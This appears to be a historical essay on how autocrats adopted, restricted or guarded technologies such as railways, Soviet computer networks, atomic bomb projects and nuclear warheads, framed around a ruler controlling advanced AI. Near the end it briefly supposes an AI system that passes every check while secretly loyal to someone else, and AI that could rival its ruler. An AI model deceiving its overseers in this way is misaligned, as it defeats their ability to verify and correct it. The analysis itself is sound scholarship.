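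Klein also disagrees about steam railways. In 1829 Franz Riepl, a professor in Vienna, proposed one from the capital to the salt mines of Galicia. Carters and innkeepers fought the plan because they feared for their livelihoods, and some engineers doubted that it could be built. Klein says that Emperor Francis was well disposed towards it, although he generally distrusted innovators. Shortly before Francis died, Riepl told him that he knew a way to bring the monarchy's most distant peoples to the walls of the capital, which was likely to alarm an emperor who feared revolution. Riepl's nineteenth-century biographer wondered what would have happened to Riepl without the Rothschild bank's backing. The bank received the railway licence within a year of Francis's death, and the first steam train ran in November 1837.

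Klein was giving an anniversary lecture in praise of Austrian railwaymen, so he had little reason to dwell on refusals. Francis may have accepted horse-drawn railways but resisted steam ones. But the Liverpool and Manchester line, which began the age of steam railways in earnest, opened in September 1830, so even on Blum's account Francis held up steam railways for less than five years. Acemoglu and Robinson say the government kept to his policy until 1848, yet in December 1841 it decided to build railways at state expense.

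Nicholas I, who ruled Russia from 1825 to 1855, is a weaker example. Acemoglu and Robinson write that Russia built only one railway line in his reign, and they cite historians who think the government feared that railways would help revolutionaries travel. But RailStaff's *History of Russian railways* (2015) describes three lines, including a short one that opened in 1837 and one from Warsaw to the Austrian border that followed in 1848. Nicholas approved the Warsaw line for military reasons, and the army first used it to carry troops sent to crush an uprising in Hungary.

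The longest was the line from St Petersburg to Moscow, which Nicholas ordered built in 1842. The government had rejected several proposals for it in 1837–39, according to *The “Ruler Legend”* (1978), an article on how Nicholas chose the route. The Worthy House's *Russia Enters the Railway Age, 1842–1855* (2025), a review of a book by the historian Richard Haywood, reports that most of his advisers, including the finance minister, at first opposed the project. They disagreed mainly about the cost and whether Russia, which already had canals and good roads on the main routes, needed railways at all.

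Nicholas hired an American engineer, and his officials persuaded American locomotive builders to open a factory in Russia. When the work fell behind, he demanded that the line open by November 1851, and it did. The line was about 400 miles long and cost around 90 million roubles, more than any Russian construction project since the founding of St Petersburg. Haywood concluded that Nicholas wanted most of the changes that railways would bring, but not a social upheaval. The reviewer is Haywood's son and thinks well of the tsar, so he is not neutral. Still, Nicholas spent this much against his finance minister's advice, which he would not have done if he had simply been afraid of railways.

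Nicholas I could see the military value of a railway between St Petersburg and Moscow. A unit that needed over four weeks to travel between the two cities by road could make the journey by train in 48 to 62 hours. But his government worried about the passengers. The interior minister wanted the line to go through Novgorod, which he thought would make a good headquarters for the police who supervised them. The Presidential Library's *Anniversary of the first government railway in Russia grand opening* lists Alexander Benckendorff, the head of the secret police, as a member of the construction committee.

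Russia still had very few railways when the Crimean War began, and none reached the Black Sea. Fear may be part of the reason, but so is a shortage of money after 1846, caused by bad harvests, epidemics and military spending. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument may be stronger for factories and schools, which brought together workers and students whom the government found hard to supervise, and which were less obviously useful to the army than railways.

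### The Soviet network that ministers did not want

In the 1960s, Soviet leaders were offered a technology that promised them more control over the country, but they didn't get it.

Officials in Moscow decided what Soviet factories should produce, using reports that passed up through the ministries. Factory managers had good reason to hide supplies and understate their capacity, since this earned them easier targets. Viktor Glushkov, director of the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, proposed a computer network known by its Russian initials, OGAS. It would connect up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices to about 200 regional computing centres and a main centre in Moscow, so planners could see what was happening in the economy without waiting for the reports. Glushkov also wanted the network to handle payments, so that the country could eventually do without cash. He expected it to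 return five times its cost over fifteen years.

An army engineer, Anatoly Kitov, had proposed a similar network in 1959. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev never supported it, according to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020). Gateway to Russia's *How the USSR tried to create its internet in the 1960s* reports that Kitov also criticised the defence ministry, and that he lost his job and his party membership.

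Glushkov was better received at first. In the late 1960s the leadership learned about ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, and welcomed proposals, according to TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was*. But the industrial ministries, the State Planning Committee and the Central Statistical Administration opposed his OGAS plan because they feared losing influence. A ministry has an advantage in bargaining with the planners when only it knows what its factories can produce, and OGAS would have given the planners that knowledge.

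Other accounts describe the statistical agency as supporting the network. By 1970 the agency was due to run it, and the plan's main opponent was the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, who did not want a rival agency to control it. The accounts may describe different stages, since an agency could oppose a network that someone else would run and later welcome one that it would run itself.

Glushkov took his plan to the Politburo, the party's top committee, on 1 October 1970. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, were absent, according to the historian Benjamin Peters. Garbuzov argued for simpler uses of computers, citing a poultry farm where they controlled the hens' lighting. The Politburo turned down Glushkov's request for funding. A party congress in 1971 was supposed to authorise the network but endorsed only an expansion of local systems for managing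 information. Glushkov's later plan for a network of computing centres also failed for lack of money.

*A Internyet comunista* (Santos Junior, 2024) describes OGAS as only partly rejected, which seems right. The leaders wanted computers but declined to pay for a system that joined the institutions together. Ministries and factories then built their own management systems, which ranged from simple automated bookkeeping to elaborate systems for processing economic data, according to a declassified CIA report. Each ministry could use these systems to watch its own factories more closely without showing outsiders what it found.

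The OGAS network would have been hard to build in any case. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 computers in operation, and the United States had 62,500. But Peters thinks institutions and politics mattered far more than technology, in a passage quoted in Yee's (2017) review of his book *How Not to Network a Nation*. In *InterNyet*, Gerovitch (2008) follows the proposals through the government agencies that debated and revised them. He concludes that the scientists wanted to reform the government with a tool whose uses the government itself defined. So the officials whose work OGAS was meant to change could decide what it would be.

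### Did Brezhnev refuse, or did his ministers?

Most of the resistance to OGAS came from officials protecting their domains. The leadership had welcomed proposals for a network, and there is little sign that Brezhnev saw it as a threat to himself. But he did not force it on his ministers the way Nicholas had forced the railway on his.

The way Brezhnev came to power may help explain this. Khrushchev had abolished most of the central economic ministries in 1957 and kept reorganising the party, and in October 1964 his colleagues removed him. Brezhnev took his place, brought the ministries back and left most officials in their jobs for years. After insiders had removed Khrushchev, Brezhnev had good reason not to threaten what they controlled. This is an inference from the politics of the time, not from anything Brezhnev is known to have said about OGAS.

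If this account is right, Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is incomplete. They argue that the main obstacle to new technology is a ruler who fears losing power, and that economic interest groups matter less because a ruler who stays in office can share the gains with them. But the ministers, who ranked below the ruler, also feared losing power. He could have offered them money, but not the control over information that made them important. A technology that would strengthen a ruler can still endanger him if the people he depends on would rather remove him than accept it.

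### Adopting a technology under guard

In the 2006 model, a ruler can only adopt a technology or block it. Acemoglu's *Nobel Lecture* (2025) sets out a broader framework in which the choice among technologies also affects how a society divides its resources. Rulers have often adopted the parts of a technology that suited them and supervised the rest.

After an American fleet reached Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's elite decided the country had to industrialise. The new government broke the power of the great lords, who could have challenged it, and left much of industry to a few wealthy families with close ties to the state. In Vienna, the builders of the East Station had to keep it low so that the guns of the nearby Arsenal would have a clear line of sight to the city centre during an uprising, according to *Named for Imperial Highnesses*. Soviet scientists in Stalin's last years worked with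 computers but avoided the ideologically suspect vocabulary of cybernetics, saying "storage" instead of "memory", as *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* recalls. Stalin also built nuclear weapons and put his secret police in charge of the project.

Rulers seem most likely to refuse a technology outright when it mainly strengthens people they cannot supervise and no foreign rival is using it against them. Francis may have refused steam railways for this reason, but his case is disputed and the delay was short. Long delays are easier to find, and they occur when a technology threatens the ruler's subordinates and he does not want it badly enough to overrule them. A ruler who expects a technology to help him against his enemies and thinks he can decide who uses it will usually adopt it and keep it under guard.

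These cases are few, and they may understate how often rulers refused new technologies, because inventors do not propose things they know they will be imprisoned for. The cases also do not test Harari's claim that AI itself could become the ruler's rival, since a technology like the railway cannot disobey. They do suggest that a ruler who shares Harari's fear is more likely to restrict AI than to go without it, especially if foreign governments are using it.

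An autocrat's generals and ministers may be a bigger obstacle than the autocrat himself. He would see an AI system that watches the whole state as a quick way to reach trouble, like the Warsaw railway. They would see it as another OGAS, and could insist, as the Soviet ministries did, on separate systems that do not share data. An autocrat who wants to keep his subordinates from combining against him might be content with that, even though he would depend, like Brezhnev, on what each of them chose to report.

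## How secret police supervised weapons scientists

Two weeks after an American atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin put Lavrenty Beria, the head of his secret police, in charge of building a Soviet one. Neither man could judge the physicists' work, but Stalin badly wanted the weapon and only they could make it. An autocrat who wants advanced AI depends similarly on his researchers, so weapons scientists under earlier dictatorships are the closest precedent for those researchers.

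*Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (Wilson Center Digital Archive), which Stalin issued on 20 August 1945, put the Soviet atomic project under a nine-man Special Committee led by Beria. Only two members were scientists: Igor Kurchatov, who directed the research, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa. The committee had its own staff and money and could give orders to other agencies. Nobody outside it could interfere in the project or ask for information about it without permission from the State Defense Committee, which Stalin chaired. The decree also put Beria in charge of spying on foreign atomic projects.

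This was a strange arrangement for a ruler as suspicious as Stalin. Saddam Hussein's security agencies competed to find plots, but Beria had no competitor in the atomic project, and he controlled the stolen documents that could show whether his own scientists were failing. Stalin gained speed, because the decree took away the ministries' power to starve the bomb project of resources, as they could have done and as they later did in blocking Glushkov's computer network. Stalin also kept some control. The committee needed his approval for its plans, and by mid-1946 he had given both police ministries to other men, though Beria still had allies there.

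By 1951 more than 600,000 people worked for the Soviet atomic project, according to the historian David Holloway in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). About half of them looked for uranium or mined it, many in East Germany. More than 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

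The laboratory opened in 1946 at Sarov, a remote settlement that soon disappeared from Soviet maps. Fences and troops surrounded it, and scientists needed permission to leave. Prisoners built much of the project's infrastructure. The Independent reports that the authorities sent survivors to distant parts of Siberia so they could not talk about what they had seen. Some of the scientists were prisoners too. Beria had run prison laboratories for aircraft designers since before the war, and another at Sungul in the Urals now studied the effects of radiation. But he left the design of the bomb to formally free scientists.

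Each nuclear plant had a secret police official known as "Beria's representative", who acted as a kind of deputy director and watched the staff. At a banquet in the late 1940s, one of them sat next to Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer and scientific head of the Sarov laboratory. He told Khariton that he got many letters about him but believed none of them. Informers could have pointed out that Khariton was Jewish, that he had studied in Cambridge, that Lenin had exiled his father, and that his mother lived in Jerusalem. Khariton therefore kept his job partly because the official chose to ignore the letters.

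### Checking work the police could not follow

Beria often asked for proof he could see or touch. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, the instruments went off the scale, but Beria was unimpressed. According to PBS, he asked to go up to the reactor and became more suspicious when Kurchatov told him it was too dangerous. At another plant, he asked how he could know a piece of metal was plutonium. The physicist Anatoly Alexandrov told him to feel its warmth. Beria said somebody could have heated it, so Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see whether it cooled.

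Beria found a better check for the bomb itself. The United States had let two Soviet observers watch its tests in the Pacific in 1946, and one of them, a physicist, was also present at the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Shortly afterwards, Beria drove up to him and asked whether the explosion had looked the same as the American ones.

Beria could use stolen documents to compare his scientists' work with the Americans', but he did not fully trust his spies either. In October 1941 a Soviet agent sent Moscow a British report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did not act on it for a year, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Beria suspected a trap. Kurchatov saw the report in late 1942 and judged it the work of very good physicists. The scientists therefore also checked the spies' material. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing Holloway's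 book in The New York Review of Books, notes that Khariton's team had to verify everything in the description of the American bomb that Klaus Fuchs, a Soviet spy at Los Alamos, supplied in 1945.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues that such documents existed. Holloway, quoted by Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), says that Kurchatov passed the information on by proposing lines of research and suggesting ideas at meetings. Some scientists admired his intuition, while others believed that a second, hidden team was working on the same problems. That belief may have made them more careful.

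Pressure from above also affected the design of the first Soviet bomb. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American plutonium bomb because they had to be quick. A copy was also safer for them than an original design that might fail. According to a popular story, Beria listed how each scientist would be punished if the first test failed, and when it succeeded he gave the highest honours to those he would have shot. Peierls reports the list as fact, PBS introduces the story with "is said to", and Holloway thinks it is untrue because nobody has found a list. People told other stories like this about Beria. Restricted Data's *Surely You're Joking, Comrade Beria* (2021) retells one in which his bed collapses and a prisoner steals his coat, and the joke is that he shoots nobody. These stories are better evidence of what the scientists feared than of what Beria did.

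### What a physicist could get away with

Before the Second World War, Soviet physicists had little protection. The secret police executed Lev Shubnikov, a leading low-temperature physicist, in November 1937, and arrested Lev Landau, one of the country's best theorists, the following April. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin the same day to defend Landau, and the police released him a year later. According to Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* (2010), Stalin became less careless with physicists' lives after he learned of the American bomb project.

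In late 1945 the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria knew no physics and was like a conductor who waves the baton but cannot read the score. In a postscript he said Stalin should show Beria the letter, since it was useful advice and not a denunciation. He also wanted to leave the Special Committee, and Stalin let him go. In August 1946 Kapitsa lost his institute too, and for years he had to work at his country house. Nuremberg.Media's *Soviet Physicist Pyotr Kapitsa Arrested* (2021) says that, according to some sources, Stalin allowed Beria to dismiss Kapitsa but not to harm him. Kapitsa got the institute back in 1955, after Stalin and Beria had died.

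Kapitsa's quarrel with Beria was about management, but Kozhevnikov (1991) notes that some Western colleagues thought Kapitsa had built the Soviet bomb, while others heard that he had lost favour for refusing to work on it. His letters gave Stalin a report on his security chief by a route the chief did not control, as Antonia had given Tiberius. Stalin protected Kapitsa but kept Beria because he was getting results.

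Stalin worried about scientists' loyalty even as he treated them generously. In January 1946 he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to worry about the cost. In his notes of the conversation, Kurchatov (1946) also recorded misgivings about whether four leading physicists, including Kapitsa, were working for the good of the country.

The physicists' most famous escape came in March 1949, when the authorities cancelled a national physics conference shortly before it was due to open. Party ideologists and some university physicists had planned to use it to attack relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist", meaning contrary to Marxist materialism. A similar meeting in August 1948 had destroyed Soviet genetics. In one version, from Kurchatov's deputy Igor Golovin, Beria asked Kurchatov whether the two theories should be abandoned, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended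 on them. In another, several leading physicists asked Beria to stop the conference, and he took the matter to Stalin. Stalin supposedly agreed, saying "we can always shoot them later", and told Beria to leave the physicists in peace.

Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports the remark as something Beria said Stalin had said. Holloway got it from physicists' memories more than forty years later, and no known document records it. The broader claim, that the regime stopped its attack on physics because it needed the physicists, has better support. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) connects the physicists' long struggle against ideological interference with the history of Soviet nuclear weapons, and Peierls also thinks this need is why the attack stopped. Even if nobody said the words, they describe protection that would last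 only as long as the regime needed the physicists.

Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017) contains a KGB report on what informers heard the physicist Lev Landau say in private from the 1940s onwards. He complained that plumbers and carpenters ran Soviet science and that people above him dictated what to study. The police knew that he despised the regime, but the regime still used his calculations for the hydrogen bomb. This resembles McMahon and Slantchev's advice to hire the best general and limit his troops, since Landau did calculations but had no access to the weapons. But fear was a large part of what kept him at work, and he left the project after Stalin died.

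A ruler needs fewer police to make scientists work when they believe the work is necessary. Andrei Sakharov refused more than once to join the atomic project before he agreed to study a hydrogen bomb, but he later wrote that he and his colleagues had thought their work absolutely necessary to keep a balance with the United States.

### The supervisor becomes the danger

After Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Beria controlled both a newly merged police ministry and the atomic project, which he had already been running, and had no superior to fear. To pre-empt him, his colleagues had army officers arrest him on 26 June at a meeting in the Kremlin, and tanks entered Moscow in case his police resisted. The party's resolution against him, published in Swedish in Marxistarkiv's *Sovjetiska partiledningen om utrensningen av Berija* (roughly, "The Soviet party leadership on the purge of Beria"), accuses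 him of using the leaders' bodyguards to spy on them and of tapping their telephones.

According to Military Review's *Thermonuclear summer of 53*, Georgy Malenkov, the new prime minister, also told the party's Central Committee on 2 July that Beria had decided to explode a hydrogen bomb without the committee's or the government's knowledge. Avraamy Zavenyagin, a senior manager of the project, said that Beria had crossed out Malenkov's name on the draft order for the test and signed it himself.

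The charge should be treated with caution. The Cold War International History Project describes the transcripts of the meeting as theatrical and says the party's top leaders largely staged the event. Malenkov had sat on the Special Committee when Stalin created it, and the project's managers had been planning a test since 1950, so he can hardly have been surprised that the bomb existed. Zavenyagin had sent Beria a progress report on it the day before the arrest, and he needed to please his new superiors. In August, Malenkov boasted about the same bomb to the Soviet parliament.

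Yet Beria could probably have kept the date of the test from his colleagues, because Stalin's decree had forbidden outsiders to ask. After Beria's arrest, they sent an official, Nikolai Shatalin, to search his office for papers on the atomic directorate, as Shatalin told the same meeting (*Beria is Condemned*, Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, 1953). Nobody has shown that Beria meant to use the bomb against his rivals. His police and wiretaps threatened them more directly than a device on a tower in Kazakhstan, which would have been little help in a struggle for power. But a successful test would have brought him prestige, and he alone would have decided when they learned of it.

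Beria's arrest did little harm to the project. A new ministry took it over the same day, and the scientists tested the bomb on 12 August. The leaders could remove him because Kurchatov and Sakharov had the knowledge the project needed, and because the army did not answer to him.

### A son-in-law in Iraq, mobs in China

Saddam Hussein's police arrested the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar in early 1980, after he spoke up for Hussain al-Shahristani, a colleague already in prison. Jafar spent about twenty months in detention. Israel bombed Iraq's French-built reactor in June 1981, and Jafar left detention that autumn to lead a secret programme to enrich uranium. Prison may have helped to recruit him, but coercion had limits. Shahristani refused to work on a bomb and stayed in prison for more than ten years, until he escaped in 1991.

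In the late 1980s Saddam put the programme under Hussein Kamel, his cousin and son-in-law, a former bodyguard with no scientific training. Kamel threatened his scientists and set up a second team to work on centrifuges in competition with Jafar's. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Kamel ordered the scientists to build a single bomb within months, using reactor fuel that was under international inspection. They had not built it when the Gulf War began.

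Under Quinlivan's theory, Kamel should have been a safe choice, because he was a relative with a great deal to lose under any other ruler. In August 1995, after a family quarrel, he fled to Jordan with his brother and their wives, both Saddam's daughters, and talked to United Nations weapons inspectors. Unlike Beria, he never threatened to take over the state, but he took its most dangerous secrets abroad. The regime rushed to hand over a large store of weapons documents, which it said Kamel had hidden on a farm. Kamel returned in February 1996 after Saddam promised to forgive him, and his own relatives killed him within days.

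In China, the danger to weapons scientists came mostly from people with no authority to supervise them. Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, and rival factions soon fought inside the weapons ministries. In June 1968, a mob from one faction beat to death Yao Tongbin, an expert on missile materials. Prime Minister Zhou Enlai then ordered officials to draw up a list of scientists for soldiers to protect.

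The protection lists did not save everyone. Zhao Jiuzhang, a pioneer of the satellite programme, killed himself that October. At the nuclear weapons base in Qinghai, officers sent from Beijing treated accidents as sabotage and looked for spies among the staff. According to later Chinese accounts, the officers had several people shot, and dozens died. China had tested its first hydrogen bomb in June 1967, before the worst of this, so its leaders may have felt they could manage without some of the people who built it. But work on long-range missiles was unfinished, and the fighting in the ministries delayed it.

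### Why terror did not ruin the Soviet bomb

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that dictators often spoil their own nuclear programmes. Rulers who bully scientists, set impossible deadlines and promote favourites destroy the professional habits the work requires. He notes that countries that started before 1970 took about seven years on average to get a bomb, while later ones took about seventeen, even though the basic science had become much easier to find. Hussein Kamel fits this argument well.

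Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi and Libyan scientists for *Unclear Physics* (2016), agrees that these regimes damaged their own programmes but puts more weight on their limited ability to manage them. The Wilson Center's summary of the book describes her argument as one about state capacity. A ruler who weakens his institutions so that they cannot threaten him also loses the means to plan a large project or notice that it is failing. In Iraq, Jafar's programme missed its targets for years before anybody senior intervened. By this reasoning, Saddam interfered too little at first, and then through a man who did not understand the work. Iraq still came much closer to a bomb than Libya, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2017) notes in its account of her findings.

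Beria threatened his scientists at least as much as Kamel threatened his, but mostly left the physics to them. Peierls writes that Kurchatov kept control of scientific policy while experienced managers ran the factories. In 1948 Kurchatov asked the theorist Igor Tamm to check another group's design for a hydrogen bomb. Tamm's team, which included Sakharov, concluded that it would not work, and Sakharov proposed a different one. They could report that an important design had failed and keep their jobs, so they had more of the professional freedom that Hymans values than one would expect from the guards and fences.

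The Soviet Union also had more scientific and industrial resources than Iraq. Physicists had built a strong community there in the 1920s and 1930s, and the state could move hundreds of thousands of people and whole factories to the project by decree. Espionage saved time on the first bomb, but it cannot explain the hydrogen bomb, because the one set of ideas Fuchs passed on about that weapon was misleading. Iraq's scientists had neither this industrial base nor a finished foreign design.

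Because the Soviet project succeeded, much of its waste is easy to overlook. The bomb came later than 1947, the date Kurchatov had first promised, and secrecy and haste helped to cause the Mayak explosion of 1957. A rich or ruthless enough state can absorb such losses, but Iraq could not absorb many. The comparison suggests that terror does most damage when it affects technical decisions, or when the state is too weak to make up for the losses. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a handful of programmes whose rulers differed in many other ways.

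### How AI researchers differ

A ruler could use most of Beria's methods in AI labs. He could put a representative in each lab, set rival teams to work, reward success lavishly, and check his researchers' work against results stolen from a competitor. That check works only for a country that is behind, since the leading country has nothing more advanced to steal.

Beria's scientists could prove that the bomb worked by exploding it, but an AI guard can pass every demonstration and still secretly be loyal to someone other than the ruler. A physicist who wanted to misuse a bomb would also have needed plutonium and a way past the troops who held it, whereas an engineer may be able to change or copy an AI model from his desk.

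The physicists had bargaining power because they were few and hard to replace. This saved their subject in 1949, but Kapitsa still lost his job because Alexandrov could run his institute instead. Leading AI researchers are also scarce, but their position may weaken if AI takes over more of the research, as Forethought expects. A ruler would then need them less and could treat them as China treated its weapons designers after 1967.

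Unlike Soviet physicists, AI researchers can also leave, at least until rulers restrict their travel. Kapitsa had worked in Cambridge for about twelve years when the Soviet government refused to let him return there in 1934. According to Khrushchev's recollections in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, the leadership again delayed letting him go abroad in the 1950s because they feared he might reveal how few atomic weapons the country had. A researcher who can take a job in another country has less reason to put up with a supervisor like Beria. But a researcher who leaves knows how the ruler's systems work, so each departure carries some of the same risk as Kamel's.

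The largest difference between the Soviet weapons project and AI research is private ownership. Stalin's decree ordered officials to transfer whatever laboratories and factories the project needed, and no shareholder could object. Many AI researchers work for companies that sell to the public, raise money from investors and depend on foreign chips or customers. If a ruler moved these researchers to a closed site, he might lose the income and outside contacts that made them useful. If he leaves them where they are, he has to deal with a company head who stands between him and the researchers, as Beria stood between Stalin and the weapons scientists. Unlike Beria, the executive does not command a police force, but he may understand the technology, and he can reward the people who build it with his own money.

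## Who held the nuclear warheads, and whether custody guarded against coups

A ruler who cannot follow his scientists' work can still decide who keeps what they build. An autocrat who wanted to keep powerful AI away from his generals might give it to his secret police. Evidence that has emerged since 1991 mostly contradicts the common account that Soviet leaders did this with their nuclear warheads, giving them to the KGB so that the army could not use them in a coup. In the coups that came close to nuclear weapons, custody gave rulers little protection.

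Custody means physical possession of a weapon, not authority to order its use. A depot commander can hold a warhead he has no right to use, while the president who has that right is a thousand miles away. Coup plotters have already decided to ignore the rules about who may give orders, so a ruler who fears them should worry most about what people are physically able to do.

In *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver explained that governments want nuclear weapons always to work when they order their use, and never to go off otherwise. Narang (2020) calls this Feaver's always/never problem. Under assertive control, the centre holds the means of using the weapons, such as the warheads or the codes. Under delegative control, commanders have everything they need to fire, so they can retaliate even if an enemy destroys the capital, but they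 can also fire without permission.

Feaver expected governments that distrust their officers to choose assertive control, and governments that fear a surprise attack to delegate. He reasoned from general principles because reliable information about new nuclear states was scarce. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) reconsiders the framework using evidence from South Asia. In *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2019), Narang objects that the two categories are too rigid. He argues that every state gives up the ability to use its weapons at some point, whoever has the authority, and that states differ mainly in when. A ruler who fears both his officers and a surprise attack will want to delay giving up that ability as long as he can, and may delay too long.

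### Did the KGB hold Soviet warheads?

Western analysts had little information about Soviet warheads during the Cold War. The Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate, which looked after them, was "effectively invisible to public view", according to FAS's *12th Main Directorate*. The KGB was much better known and seemed a natural custodian for a party that distrusted its generals.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a different history. During the first decade, the nuclear industry stored and assembled the bombs and would have delivered them to the troops. Beria, a former secret police chief, did oversee that industry and the earliest weapons until his arrest in June 1953, after which the new Ministry of Medium Machine Building took over. Purges then reduced the number of state security officers in the nuclear complex, as the CIA's *Cold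 War Atomic Intel* describes. The KGB was not created until March 1954, when the ministry was already in charge.

In 1958 responsibility for the warheads passed to the 12th Main Directorate. Eurasia Daily Monitor's *General Declares Russian Nukes Secure* (2007) reports that Stalin created the directorate in September 1947 to supervise nuclear tests. The dates probably mark different stages, since a body that supervised tests could have taken on the warheads later.

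| Period and weapons | Who had the warheads | How the troops would get them |
|---|---|---|
| Until June 1953 | Beria's atomic project | The leadership had to order their release |
| 1953 to 1958 | Ministry of Medium Machine Building | The leadership had to order their release |
| From 1958, warheads in storage | 12th Main Directorate | Its crews would take them to the missiles and aircraft |
| From the late 1950s, naval weapons at sea | The ship's crew | The crew took custody when the weapons came aboard |
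| From the second half of the 1960s, missiles in silos | The missile crew | Specialists fitted the warhead and handed over the armed missile |

Podvig describes these transfers without giving the KGB any part in them. He relies partly on the 12th Main Directorate's published history, which might understate a rival service's role, and there is less detail for the early 1950s than for later years. But by the late 1960s crews of the regular armed forces had custody of armed missiles, which the common account of KGB custody cannot explain. The KGB had officers throughout the armed forces to look for disloyalty, and Western writers may have mistaken this surveillance for custody of the warheads.

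Once the crews held armed missiles, the leadership relied on communications to restrain them. In peacetime the system could not physically carry out a launch order. The political leadership first had to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a later order to fire. He thinks the party leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff all had to join a call beforehand, though there is no reliable account of exactly who took part. The party leader almost certainly could not order a launch alone. The designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

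### China's central store

China comes closer to the common account of the Soviet Union. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) lists 45 missile brigades around the country, but a separate unit called Base 67 handles the warheads. Its headquarters are in Baoji, Shaanxi province, with a central underground store nearby and smaller stores in the missile force's regions. Arms Control Wonk's *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010) quotes the analyst Mark Stokes, who writes that the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces, keeps strict control through this system. A brigade commander who joined a plot would therefore have no warheads for the brigade's missiles.

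Still, Base 67 belongs to the same missile force as the brigades, so China has given the warheads to a separate part of the same service, not to a rival service. The arrangement may also be weakening. China has built several hundred missile silos since about 2020 and sends missile submarines on regular patrols. If it keeps warheads on those missiles, their crews will have custody, as Soviet crews did.

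The best-known threat to China's control of its nuclear weapons concerns Lop Nor, the test site in Xinjiang. In early 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, the regional military commander, Wang Enmao, reportedly warned Beijing that he would seize the site if radicals were allowed to keep attacking him. Threatening to occupy a test site falls well short of trying to commandeer nuclear weapons, though the Taipei Times (2023) lists China among the places where people have tried to do so. Wang seems to have wanted to keep his own position, not to replace Mao. China tested its first hydrogen bomb at Lop Nor that June, so any threat he made did not stop the work. The episode still suggests that a regional commander could see a nuclear site as something to bargain with.

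### Other reasons to lock up a warhead

Most of these arrangements would have made sense even without any fear of a coup. Soviet crews kept the first bombs in pieces, and only specialists could assemble them. Early missiles took so long to prepare that a warhead already in place would have saved little time. A few large stores are also cheaper to guard than many small ones, and easier to hide from foreign spies.

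Accidents were another concern. *Soviet nuclear support troops ("mute" troops) and exercise "Uranium-6"*, an article about the 12th Main Directorate's units, reports that some of their members were careless. Stokes mentions accidents and unauthorised use as reasons for China's system. Unauthorised use could mean use by coup plotters, but also by a frightened officer who misreads an alarm.

The United States also put its early nuclear weapons in civilian custody, though it had little reason to fear that its generals would seize power. The Atomic Energy Commission took custody of the weapons in 1947, and President Harry Truman refused the next year to transfer them to the armed forces. The military gradually took custody during the 1950s. Civilian custody of early Soviet bombs is therefore weak evidence that Stalin or his successors were coup-proofing.

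Soviet leaders put their nuclear warheads under the defence minister, which they would not have done if they had used custody mainly to prevent coups. In October 1957 Khrushchev dismissed the defence minister, Marshal Georgy Zhukov, whom he suspected of building up personal power in the army. The next year the party gave the warheads to Zhukov's old ministry. It may have trusted his successor more, but it was willing to put its most powerful weapons under whoever held the job. It later gave armed missiles to their crews because speed had become more important. Chinese leaders kept warheads in central storage for longer, but their policy of never using nuclear weapons first also gave them less need for speed.

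### Algeria, April 1961

In April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers because they feared that President Charles de Gaulle would let Algeria become independent. France had already tested three nuclear devices in the Algerian desert, and *A Nuclear Coup* (2012), Arms Control Wonk's review of a study by the French analyst Bruno Tertrais, says it was preparing a fourth test when the generals rebelled. One of them, Maurice Challe, reportedly asked the officers in charge not to set off the device but to keep it for the rebels.

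They did not do as he asked. Technicians moved the device by night from its base at Reggane to a firing tower about fifty kilometres away and exploded it on 25 April, as the rebellion was failing. The website Cockpit DZ quotes Yves Rocard, a physicist who worked on the French bomb, as saying that they took no elementary precautions about the weather. He said the purpose was to leave no atomic bomb at the site and make the rebels less interested in it.

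It is less clear whether Paris brought the test forward. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) raises this as an open question, and France had been planning the test anyway. Rocard's recollection is evidence that the government hurried, but weaker evidence that it would otherwise have waited. The rebels would have struggled to use a test device as a weapon without specialists and a way to deliver it, but they could have bargained with it. France avoided that danger by detonating the device.

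### Moscow, August 1991

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday house in Crimea. They included the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) examines what happened to the case of communications equipment he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch. According to the Taipei Times, with Gorbachev cut off from the chain of command, authority fell to officers with links to the plotters.

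The Defence Ministry's 12th Main Directorate held the Soviet warheads and answered to the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, although common accounts give custody to the KGB. KGB custody would not have protected Gorbachev from the August 1991 coup, because the KGB's chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, plotted alongside Yazov. Dividing control between separate guards protects a ruler only while their chiefs do not join forces against him.

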